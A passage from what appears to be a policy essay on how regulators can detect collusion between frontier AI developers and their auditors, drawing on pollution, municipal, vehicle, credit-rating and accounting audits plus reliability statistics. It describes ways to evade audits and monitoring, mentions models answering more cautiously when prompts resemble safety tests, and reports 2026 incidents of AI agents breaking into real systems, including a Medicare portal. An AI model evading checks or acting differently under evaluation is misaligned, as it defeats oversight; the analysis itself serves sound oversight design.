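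So the Gujarat results do not show what a central fund would achieve by itself, though some proposals for AI auditing centre on such a fund. They also do not show how long the improvement would last, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year under either system, even though the law allowed the regulator to close them for it.

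### Random assignment in Italian towns

Italian town councils used to choose the accountants who audited their books, and could reappoint them. A law of 2011 replaced this with a public draw by computer from a regional list of qualified auditors. The change was still recent when Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its own auditor. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, calculate that councils had reappointed 57 percent of auditors under the old rule. Under the draw, the same auditor returned to the same town 0.3 percent of the time.

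The law took effect in each town only when the sitting auditor's three-year term ran out. Since those dates had nothing to do with the reform, researchers could compare towns that had already switched with towns that had not. The reform changed only how auditors were chosen, so it comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of one part of the package.

Two studies disagree about how randomly assigning auditors affected towns' finances. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, finds that towns with randomly assigned auditors improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more tax. Using data on about 8,000 towns from 2008 to 2015, Barone and colleagues find that reported surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per resident and that towns failed more of the official tests of financial health.

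Either result could reflect better auditing. Vannutelli's suggests that independent auditors made mayors manage money better. Barone and colleagues argue that the old auditors had let councils make their accounts look better than they were, and that the new ones stopped this. To support this, they compared the leading digits of figures in town accounts with Benford's law, which describes how much more common small leading digits are than large ones in genuine accounts. Invented figures tend to depart from this pattern. Random assignment made no difference across the country as a whole, but it brought accounts closer to the pattern in central and southern Italy, where councils had reappointed auditors most often.

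The evidence for the fall in surpluses is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. The fall shrinks to between €9 and €15 when Barone and colleagues drop the most extreme values, and in towns with more than 15,000 people, reported surpluses rose. Much of the fall comes from comparisons with towns in autonomous regions that did not adopt the reform during those years, where finances may have differed for other reasons. Comparing only towns that switched at different times gives estimates much closer to zero, and one of the three is positive.

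Neither study had anyone like the engineering colleges to recheck a sample of towns and establish what their accounts should have shown, so a change in the reported figures could reflect more honest auditing, better management or both.

Vannutelli also finds that random assignment helped most where the risk of capture had been greatest, and helped more when the auditor had more expertise. She sees a possible trade-off in random assignment, which prevents a mayor from choosing a friendly auditor but also from choosing one who knows the town.

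### Competition among car inspectors

A regulator that lets companies choose their auditors might hope that competition will at least reward good work. New York State's car inspections offer a way to check this, because the state fixes the price of an emissions test (about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere) and licensed garages must compete on something else. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other stations between 2007 and 2010.

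Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests. Those whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and the station stood to lose far more than the test fee. Servicing and repairs on one popular model cost an estimated $2,200 a year, about half of which was gross profit. A station therefore benefited from a false pass mostly through other business with the same customer, much like the consulting contract that Larkfield might offer Brook.

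Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the controls. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so even the lowest estimate means that one more nearby rival led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues controlled for make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, in case stations in busy areas saw cleaner cars. They also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These stations had no customers to lose, and nearby competitors did not make them more lenient. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched stations.

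Competition between garages also increased leniency more for cars from 2000 or earlier, which were easier to pass falsely. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on the older cars and only one on newer cars.

New stations responded to competition with more leniency than established ones, which suggests that they used leniency to win customers when they could not offer a lower price. This happened even though the state actively enforced its licensing rules. In 2010 alone, it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The study cannot show how much more lenient stations would have been without these penalties, but the penalties evidently did not remove the pressure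 to please customers. The study's main weakness is that Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates and never retested the cars.

### Credit ratings with new rivals and different payers

Credit ratings are a closer match to frontier AI in one respect, since a few agencies dominate the market. For decades there were effectively two, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). A third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch's share grew faster with those where it grew more slowly.

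Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became a less accurate guide to the interest investors demanded on a bond. The ratings also predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's market share was low, a company that S&P rated as speculative was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as one it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, it was only 2.2 times as likely. Becker and Milbourn suggest that the older agencies expected less future profit and so had less reason to protect their reputations, as Strausz's model would predict. They note that feedback on a rating's accuracy is slow and imprecise, because defaults are rare and can come years later. In such a market, they add, an agency's concern for its reputation could help sustain quality.

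However, Fitch did not enter industries at random, so Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out other explanations, for example by using only the part of Fitch's growth that its 1995 market shares could have predicted. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, accounted differently for unobserved features of an industry that might affect both its ratings and Fitch's share, and found no link between Fitch's share and ratings. The evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The harm from competition therefore seems to depend on who the new competitor is and how the existing agencies respond. The credit-rating evidence for this harm is weaker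 than the evidence from New York.

Other studies have looked at who pays rating agencies rather than how many agencies there are. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied S&P's switch in the 1970s from charging investors for corporate bond ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's already charged issuers, so its ratings of the same bonds served as a benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to match them afterwards. They rose only for bonds on which S&P could expect higher fees or whose credit quality was lower. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

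Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, because an investor-paid agency might be too harsh. But if an agency's bond ratings vary with the fees it expects from issuers, the fees are probably influencing the ratings.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The case for changing who chooses the auditor is strongest where someone also checks the auditor's work, but those checks would be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. The engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors and compared their readings with a numerical limit. If Brook reported that Larkfield's model gave no useful help with biological weapons and a second team disagreed, the second team might just have found a better way past the safeguards. No agreed measure of safety would settle which team had done the job properly.

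Having few audits would also make false results harder to detect. Duflo and colleagues could tell false readings from natural variation because they had hundreds of pairs of original and repeat readings. If five frontier developers were each audited once a year, a regulator that repeated every audit would have only 25 pairs after five years, and the models and tests would probably have changed several times by then.

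Random assignment would still remove one reason for leniency, since Brook's chance of auditing Larkfield again would no longer depend on what it reported. But the two would still deal with each other regularly. If there were only three accredited auditors and the regulator picked one at random each year, Brook would audit Larkfield about once every three years, whereas an Italian auditor would almost never be assigned a given town. Larkfield could also go on offering jobs, consulting work or access to its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it is costly to learn how a client works, which is surely true of an AI developer. This would make audits better informed, but it would also give the two sides more time to start colluding.

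Vannutelli's result on expertise is another reason for caution about assigning auditors at random. To draw from a long list, a regulator would have to include some auditors who are not competent to test a frontier model. If it listed only competent auditors, it might have very few to choose from.

An AI regulator could apply other lessons without measuring safety. Audit fees in Gujarat were a warning sign because they were too low to cover the work. The regulator could require auditors to disclose their fees and hours, and compare both with what a serious evaluation takes. It could also ask what other business an auditor does with the developer, since New York's garages made their money from other business with the customers whose cars they tested. And it would have to be willing to delay a release, because Gujarat's plants responded to honest reports only where they expected punishment.

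The problem behind the Italian disagreement would arise after any such reform. Suppose a regulator began assigning auditors to AI developers, and twice as many developers failed their audits. The auditors might have become stricter, or the new models might be more dangerous. The regulator could not tell which without independent evidence about the models.

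## How can a regulator tell whether an audit was accurate?

To find out whether Brook was right about Larkfield, a regulator needs evidence that neither of them controls. The table ranks seven possible sources by how much each could raise the detection probability before anyone gets hurt. The delays and costs are rough judgements, because regulators have little experience of checking AI audits.

| Evidence | Delay after the audit | Cost | Main source of error | How a colluding pair could hide |
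|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-check of selected tests | Weeks | Part of an audit | The model has changed, or the testers differ in skill | Give the back-checkers a safer version of the model |
| Second auditor's full result | Months | A whole audit | Both auditors use the same weak methods | Arrange for a lenient second auditor |
| Working papers | Weeks | Experts' reading time | Tidy records of a poor audit | Invent results, or leave awkward files unopened |
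| Insider's disclosure | Unpredictable | Low, until someone has to verify it | A mistaken or aggrieved source | Tell few people and bind them to silence |
| Incident | Months or years | An investigation | A cause unrelated to the audit | Leave it unreported, or blame the user |
| Final harm | Years, or never | The harm itself | Many possible causes | Deny that the model contributed |
| Auditor's report | None | Almost nothing | Honest mistakes | Write whatever they have agreed |

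The audit report ranks last as evidence because the auditor who writes it may be colluding, although it does commit the auditor to claims that others can test. A second full audit may reveal more than a back-check, but a regulator can afford more back-checks. Only an insider is likely to provide direct evidence of the bargain itself, such as a message promising the auditor next year's contract, but a regulator cannot schedule an insider's disclosure.

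Combining these sources raises the chance of detection. Suppose a regulator back-checks one audit in five, a back-check exposes a false certificate 60 percent of the time, and an insider comes forward in one case in twenty. The detection probability is then about 0.16. With a $2m rent and a $5m fine, Brook would refuse benefits of up to about $3.8m. If the regulator back-checked every audit, the probability would rise to 0.62 and the limit to about $14m. Checking every audit would be expensive in most industries, but less so here because there are few frontier developers.

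### Inspecting the auditor's files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the accountants who audit US public companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits. They choose most of these for their risk and some at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

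Part I.A of the inspection report covers the most serious failures, which are audits where the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The audited company's accounts may still have been correct, and accounts may be wrong even when the auditor's file looks complete. An AI regulator could check auditors' evidence in the same way before anyone agrees on how to measure safety, since an inspector can establish that Brook never ran a test it relied on. This would work less well against an auditor that carefully fabricated its records.

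Inspectors who choose audits by risk find more bad ones per inspection, but the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to the audit firm's other work. Random selection allows a fairer estimate and stops auditors from predicting which clients the inspectors will ignore. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the body overseeing AI auditors inspect a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that have drawn credible complaints. Some of its authors work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation.

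Inspection results can be hard to interpret too. The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the four largest accounting firms fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a sceptical post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the earlier trend would have produced 17 percent rather than 8. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the board and the inspection programme had mostly changed by the time these results appeared. PCAOB staff have since reported improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). Canada's national audit regulator, CPAB (2026), reported significant findings in 23 percent of the files it inspected in 2025, compared with 24 percent the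 year before, although it inspects a different group of firms.

The American decline could reflect better auditing, a different choice of audits to inspect, or more lenient inspectors. To find out, someone would have to give a sample of the same files to other inspectors. An AI regulator should probably plan for such checks from the start, since its own inspectors may also hope to work for a developer.

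Inspection also deters less if its findings have few consequences. The PCAOB's financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6m (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). The board publishes certain criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026). This gives firms a reason to improve, but clients may never learn of a weakness that lasted for most of a year.

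The system is also expensive. The SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1m for 2026, which covers all the board's work, including enforcement. Most of the money comes from fees on public companies and brokers. An AI regulator would have far fewer audits to inspect, but its inspectors would need to understand frontier models.

### Blind tests

An inspector who reads Brook's files may not be able to tell whether Brook overlooked something. Forensic laboratories face a similar problem and use proficiency tests, in which an examiner analyses a sample for which the organiser already knows the correct answer. In a blind test, the sample is disguised as an ordinary case, so the examiner has no reason to take unusual care. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests for AI evaluators and suggest hiding some of them in routine work where feasible.

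The regulator might test Brook with a model whose safeguards an engineer has deliberately weakened. The test would be hard to keep secret, because Brook would be suspicious of a frontier developer it had never heard of, and Larkfield could warn Brook if the regulator borrowed a Larkfield model. It would be easier to plant something smaller, such as an alarming record among thousands of logs that Brook has agreed to review. The regulator would also need to include harmless cases, since otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting everything as dangerous.

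Blind tests can reveal incompetence, carelessness and general leniency, but are unlikely to expose a bargain with one client. Brook could pass every planted test and still give Larkfield a false certificate, much as audit firms in Gujarat reported more honestly at some plants than at others.

### Repeating the audit's tests

A back-check examines the audit that Larkfield may have paid to influence. An AI regulator must first decide how to repeat that audit. Its staff could rerun Brook's recorded prompts to test whether Brook reported its results truthfully. They could also search for dangers using their own methods to test whether Brook's were good enough.

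Dangerous answers to Brook's own prompts are stronger evidence of dishonesty than a danger that appears only in a fresh search. Suppose Brook recorded no dangerous answers in 100 attempts, but the regulator's staff run the same prompts thousands of times and get dangerous answers 6 percent of the time. If the model and its settings are the same and each attempt is independent, an honest auditor would have had only about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing none.

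Back-checks can also wrong honest auditors. If each back-check has a 5 percent chance of contradicting an accurate audit, an auditor that is always accurate and is checked once a year has a 40 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once in ten years. A regulator would therefore need to confirm a bad result before revoking accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve of money for replication and retesting. Neither the companies that pay into it nor the original auditor could block its use.

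### Paying auditors to be vigilant

A regulator also has to decide how its discoveries should affect auditors' pay. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch would fail to encourage thoroughness. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread as players copy those who do better. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) applies the model to auditors specifically and tests more of its assumptions.

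The game has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A government sets the auditors' pay but cannot see which are high-quality. Each auditor first chooses whether to be high or low quality. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time but loses 1 unit, because it must invest in tools and staff. A low-quality auditor never catches one and breaks even.

Companies race in pairs for a prize. An unsafe company moves faster, but it may cause a disaster and lose everything. If an auditor catches it, it has to slow to half a safe company's speed. Each company sees how good its auditor is before it decides how to behave. It can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its auditor is high-quality.

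In one of the paper's examples, an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60 percent chance of disaster. Under low-quality auditors, the payoff formulas give two safe companies 49 units each and two unsafe companies 30 each. But a company that is safe while its rival is unsafe gets −1, because it spends on safety and loses the race. A high-quality auditor makes safety worthwhile even against an unsafe rival, because the safe company could then expect 39, compared with about 25 if it were unsafe too.

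The government can pay auditors in two ways. With bounties, it pays an auditor only for catching an unsafe company. With what Bova and colleagues call "Vigilant Incentives", it pays every auditor and takes the payment back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table shows an auditor's expected profit if the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
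|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains why Bova and colleagues reject bounties. A good auditor's clients behave safely, which leaves it nobody to catch, so it loses money precisely because it is an effective deterrent. Vigilant payments reward that deterrence. The low-quality auditor's clients are unsafe, and it misses them and has to return its payment. If high quality costs an auditor k more than low quality, and a low-quality auditor catches an unsafe company with probability p, the payment g makes high quality worthwhile when

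g > k/(1 − p²).

The square is presumably there because companies race in pairs and the auditor has to catch both. In the example, k is 1 and p is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough.

Bova and colleagues then calculate how often each combination of strategies would occur in the long run. When companies would be unsafe without good auditors, bounties give auditors no reason to invest, and companies remain unsafe. Vigilant payments lead many auditors to invest, but not all. As the top row shows, a low-quality auditor earns more than a good one once companies are safe regardless of what that auditor does, so auditors cut back until unsafe conduct returns.

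Another objection to bounties is that auditors could exaggerate dangers to collect them. Bova et al. find that vigilant payments stop working if bounties make up even a fifth of the total. They also find that vigilant payments reduce risk less when there are about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number in frontier AI, than when there are 50.

### When the regulator cannot discover misses

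In this game, the government discovers every miss. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it would need to monitor AI companies independently, but they do not calculate what happens if it often fails to notice. Their payoffs make this easy to work out. If the government discovers a miss with probability d, a low-quality auditor loses its payment only that often, and the condition becomes

g > k/(d(1 − p²)).

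With a payment of 1.2 units, the scheme works only if the government discovers more than about 83 percent of misses. The payment has to exceed 2 units if the government discovers half of them, 10 if it discovers one in ten, and 50 if it discovers one in fifty. If it discovers none, no payment is large enough, and careless auditors collect the full vigilant payment.

The game also leaves out collusion, though Bova et al. recognise that a company's rewards could outweigh the government's. If Larkfield gave its auditor a benefit worth 2 units for not looking, the government's payment to the auditor would have to exceed 6 units, even if the government discovered half of all the unsafe companies that auditors missed. Fining auditors for these misses would reduce the payment needed. But even a high-quality auditor in this game misses 40 percent of unsafe companies, and Bova et al. warn that auditors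 might leave the market if good ones faced large fines.

The case for vigilant payments over bounties is convincing if companies can see how good their auditors are. But like the threat of revocation, it depends on a reliable way to discover false certificates. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy partly avoided this problem because it did not depend on anyone's misconduct. A back-check could expose an invented reading even at a clean plant, so auditors still had a reason to work carefully when their clients behaved well.

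### When developers know the schedule

A regulator could try to find more misses by monitoring a developer's system after release, but the developer supplies much of the data. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports one figure in each of 12 rounds and an auditor who checks that figure against the true value in some of them. For Larkfield, the figure might be the share of dangerous requests that its safeguards block.

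The simulated firm can mislead the auditor in five ways. It can report an out-of-date figure, add 5 percentage points to every figure, pick the most flattering of five estimates, or exaggerate while reporting on a smaller sample. It can also report honestly when it expects a check and exaggerate otherwise.

A firm that knows the dates of the checks can use this last tactic without being caught. Choosing the dates at random does not help if the auditor publishes them. When the auditor kept four random dates secret, it caught the firm in all 30 runs, whether the firm exaggerated constantly or tried to guess the dates. A firm that picks four rounds to be honest in has a 1 in 495 chance of guessing all four dates and escaping.

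This result is less reassuring if Larkfield needs to mislead the regulator only once. If it exaggerated only in the round before a major release, four secret checks in 12 rounds would miss it two times in three. The regulator would need to check every release and also make random checks in between.

A firm can hide exaggeration by using a smaller sample, which widens the auditor's margin of error. When the true figure is near one half, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 10 with 100, so a 5-point exaggeration goes unnoticed in the smaller sample. Requiring at least 500 cases exposes this tactic at the first check, but it also flags firms that honestly have fewer. Another policy is to check every round after a suspicious result. If the firm exaggerates constantly, this halves the misreporting that goes unchecked compared with checking every third round, but it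 has no effect if the firm is honest at every scheduled check.

Burnat and Davidson's simulation includes no profits or penalties for the firm and uses no data from real companies, so it cannot show how often developers would behave this way. They also assume that an auditor who checks a figure learns the truth, which is optimistic when the figure measures a model's dangerous abilities. But the simulation's lesson about secrecy applies to checks on Brook too. A regulator can announce how often it back-checks auditors, as Gujarat's researchers did, without revealing which audits it will choose.

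### Telling collusion from error

Suppose the regulator learns a year after Brook's audit that Larkfield's model does help people build biological weapons. Brook may have colluded, or its methods may have been too weak. Larkfield may have given Brook a safer version of the model. The model's training may also have made it respond more cautiously to prompts that look like a safety evaluation, which could happen without anyone at Larkfield intending it.

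To distinguish between these explanations, the regulator needs access to the exact version that Brook tested, along with Brook's prompts, settings and raw results. Larkfield could keep the model available for retesting without handing over its weights. It could also give the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. The fingerprint would show whether Brook tested the same version that Larkfield later sold.

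The regulator's staff could start by rerunning Brook's prompts to check for misreporting. If the answers are safe again, the staff could reword the prompts to resemble ordinary use. Dangerous answers to the reworded prompts would suggest that the model behaves more safely when a prompt looks like a test. If only a new attack method gets past the safeguards, Brook's methods most likely were weak or have since become outdated.

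Accurate records do not rule out collusion, because Brook may have chosen tests that it expected Larkfield to pass. A plan written in advance makes this harder to hide. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to record the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they need before testing begins, and to justify any later changes in writing. The final report would separate planned test results from exploratory findings. Brook could still follow up a surprising result, but it could not quietly drop a planned test that went badly.

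Brook never requested the log files that it suspected would be awkward for Larkfield. If the plan listed those files, Brook would also have to explain why it did not read them. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that auditors record their requests for further access and report what they could not assess. An auditor could then validly find that the evidence was insufficient, so Larkfield would not pass by withholding files.

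A colluding auditor and developer might agree on a weak audit plan. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check whether an auditor's requests for information are proportionate, which mainly protects developers from excessive demands. To guard against collusion, it would also have to check whether the plan demands too little. That takes expertise, and it has to happen before the audit, when the regulator knows least about the model.

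The regulator often won't need to prove why Brook failed. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each quality review end in acceptance, acceptance with corrections or a finding of material deficiency. An auditor would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated deficiencies would get no new assignments and have its accreditation reviewed. Brook could then face a penalty for skipping planned tests without good reason, whether to save money or to please Larkfield. If Brook had done all the planned work properly and still missed the danger, the regulator could require better methods without revoking Brook's accreditation.

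An auditor could still follow an adequate plan without trying very hard. Finding a way past a model's safeguards takes persistence and imagination, and Brook's files might record 200 hours of red-teaming but not the fact that its best people spent those hours on another client.

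## How can auditors be judged when failures are rare or slow to appear?

Serious AI failures may be so rare, or surface so late, that an honest auditor and a colluding one have identical records for years. A regulator that cannot tell from Brook's files how hard Brook searched may therefore learn little by waiting to see what Brook's clients' models do. Waiting works where bad inspections soon cause visible harm, as when an inspector passes filthy kitchens and diners fall ill.

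### What a clean record proves

Suppose Brook certifies ten developers. If it audits honestly, each developer has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year, because even good audits miss things. If it colludes, the chance is 3 percent. The table shows how likely Brook is to have a clean record, with no serious failure at any client.

| Years | Clean record if honest | Clean record if colluding | Odds favouring honesty |
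|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 74% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 61% | 22% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 37% | 5% | 7.7 to 1 |
| 15 | 22% | 1% | 21 to 1 |

The last column divides the honest figure by the colluding one. A regulator that started with even odds and wanted 20-to-1 odds that an auditor with no failures was honest would have to wait about fifteen years. By then, 78 percent of honest auditors would have had at least one failure.

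A failure is about three times as likely when the auditor colludes, so one failure only triples the odds of collusion. If the regulator initially believed that one auditor in ten colludes, a failure at one of Brook's clients would raise the probability that Brook colludes to about one in four. That is enough to justify inspecting Brook's files, though it is weak grounds for revoking its accreditation.

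Revoking after the first failure would also weaken the honesty condition. A colluding auditor would last a little over three years on average, but an honest one only about ten. With a rent of $2m a year, an honest Brook's expected future income would fall from $18m to about $9m, so it would have less to lose by colluding.

These results depend on the assumed failure rates and the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, the regulator would reach 20 to 1 in about two months. With ten clients and failures a tenth as common as assumed, it would need about 150 years.

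### The rule of three

A regulator might instead ask how high the failure rate could be, given that nothing has gone wrong. If each developer has a yearly failure rate of p, the chance of n developer-years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the answer is roughly

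p = 3/n.

If no failures appear in a set of observations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, at about three divided by the number of observations. An auditor who works with ten developers for fifteen years without a known failure has 150 developer-years of observations, so the failure rate could still be as high as 2 percent a year. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take thirty such years with the same ten developers.

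The rule also applies to Brook's tests. If its staff make 1,000 independent attempts to get past Larkfield's safeguards and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be 0.3 percent. If people make 10,000 similar attempts against the released model each year, about thirty might succeed. Real attackers may also use methods that Brook's staff never tried, and the rule does not account for those.

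Engineers met this problem long before AI. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far anyone can trust a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with almost no idea what it is. The chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is then

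t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50 percent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 percent. Civil aircraft systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers would have to test a program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even a 50 percent chance that it would run for another billion without failure.

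Running many copies of an AI model at once shortens the wait for rare failures, and a popular model accumulates hours of use far faster than an aircraft does. But Littlewood and Strigini's argument requires test conditions to resemble the conditions that matter, and ordinary chatbot use includes very few serious attempts to build a biological weapon.

Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Larkfield could repair every weakness Brook finds and still have the rarest ones left.

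Other evidence, such as a record of past success, provides only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By the same reasoning, an auditor with five sound audits has about a one in seven chance of getting the next one wrong. A strong prior reason for trust would change these estimates, but it would need its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex systems are extremely reliable, but say that engineers can know this only after a great deal of use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a later industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, also reflects the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability by testing.

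One of their solutions is to avoid depending on such reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate protections too. An AI regulator could ask Brook to certify only what its tests can support, such as that a named set of attacks succeeds less than 0.3 percent of the time, and require other safeguards against risks the tests can't rule out. The regulator could then check Brook's claim without waiting for a disaster.

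### Few developers, shared causes and changing models

A frontier AI auditor may have fewer than ten clients. With three, Brook would need almost fifty clean years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

The calculation also treats each developer's failures as independent. In spring 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests run by Irregular, a company that assesses models' security risks for their developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which arose in a single test scenario. If a failure is three times as likely under collusion, a regulator would multiply the odds of collusion by 81 if it counted the four companies' breaches as independent failures, but only by three if it counted them as one failure.

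It can be unclear how many failures have occurred. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in different scenarios, all involving unintended internet access, which could be counted as one failure or three. Both companies involved attribute the error to people rather than to collusion, but a regulator judging an auditor would have to settle both the count and the cause before calculating a failure rate.

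Shared causes of failure also weaken the evidence from a clean record. If all ten of Brook's clients relied on the same safeguard, and it would either hold for all of them or fail for all of them, a clean year would count as one developer-year of evidence instead of ten. Hiring different auditors may not solve this. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. Two honest auditors could likewise miss the same danger because it is hard to detect.

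Models also keep changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If only the last three years of Brook's record were relevant to its current audits, the best evidence its ten clients could provide would favour honesty by less than 2 to 1. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failure would show that it had not.

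More capable models may also fail more often, however good their auditors are. If the failure rate under honest auditors rose from 1 to 2 percent while the rate under colluding auditors stayed at 3 percent, a single failure would multiply the odds of collusion by 1.5 instead of 3. Comparing auditors would help to distinguish a general rise in danger from one auditor's leniency, but there may be only two or three auditors to compare.

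### Penalties that arrive late

Delay weakens a penalty even if eventual discovery is certain. Brook discounts a loss T years away by a factor of δ^T. At δ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives after ten years counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one.

In the earlier example, discovery cost Brook $23m in fines and lost rent. A ten-year delay reduces that to $8m in today's terms. If half of false certificates come to light, Brook would refuse benefits only up to $4m, compared with $11.5m without the delay. The regulator would have to almost triple both the rent and the fine to make up the difference. For an auditor with an annual discount factor of 0.7, a penalty ten years away deters less than 3 percent as much as the same penalty today.

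Brook might also have closed by then. If it has a 5 percent chance of closing in any year, the penalty keeps only about 21 percent of its deterrent effect. Even if Brook survives, with 15 percent of its staff leaving each year, only about a fifth of those who worked on the audit would remain after ten years. The others would have little to fear from a revocation.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that leniency made business sense for credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, because they would have lost market share at once if they had refused to inflate ratings, while any penalty was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival. A late penalty can be fatal, as it was for Arthur Andersen, whose clients abandoned it after Enron. But Scholl adds that governments have since chosen not to destroy large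 accounting firms, for fear of leaving too few.

### How long the 2026 breaches stayed hidden

Several breaches in 2026 involved AI agents, models that can browse the web and run commands on their own. In two cases, a failure went unnoticed for a long time even though a company had a record of it.

| | Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI agent) | Three companies' systems (Google's Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
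| Breach | 18 June | May |
| Developer learns of it | 11 August | End of July |
| Victims told | 10 September | By 18 September |
| Public told | 23 September | 18 September |
| Breach to public disclosure | 97 days | 110 to 140 days |

An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI took another 30 days to notify the agency that runs the portal, and that it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

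The notice went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the notice took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister announced the breach on 23 September and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed it.

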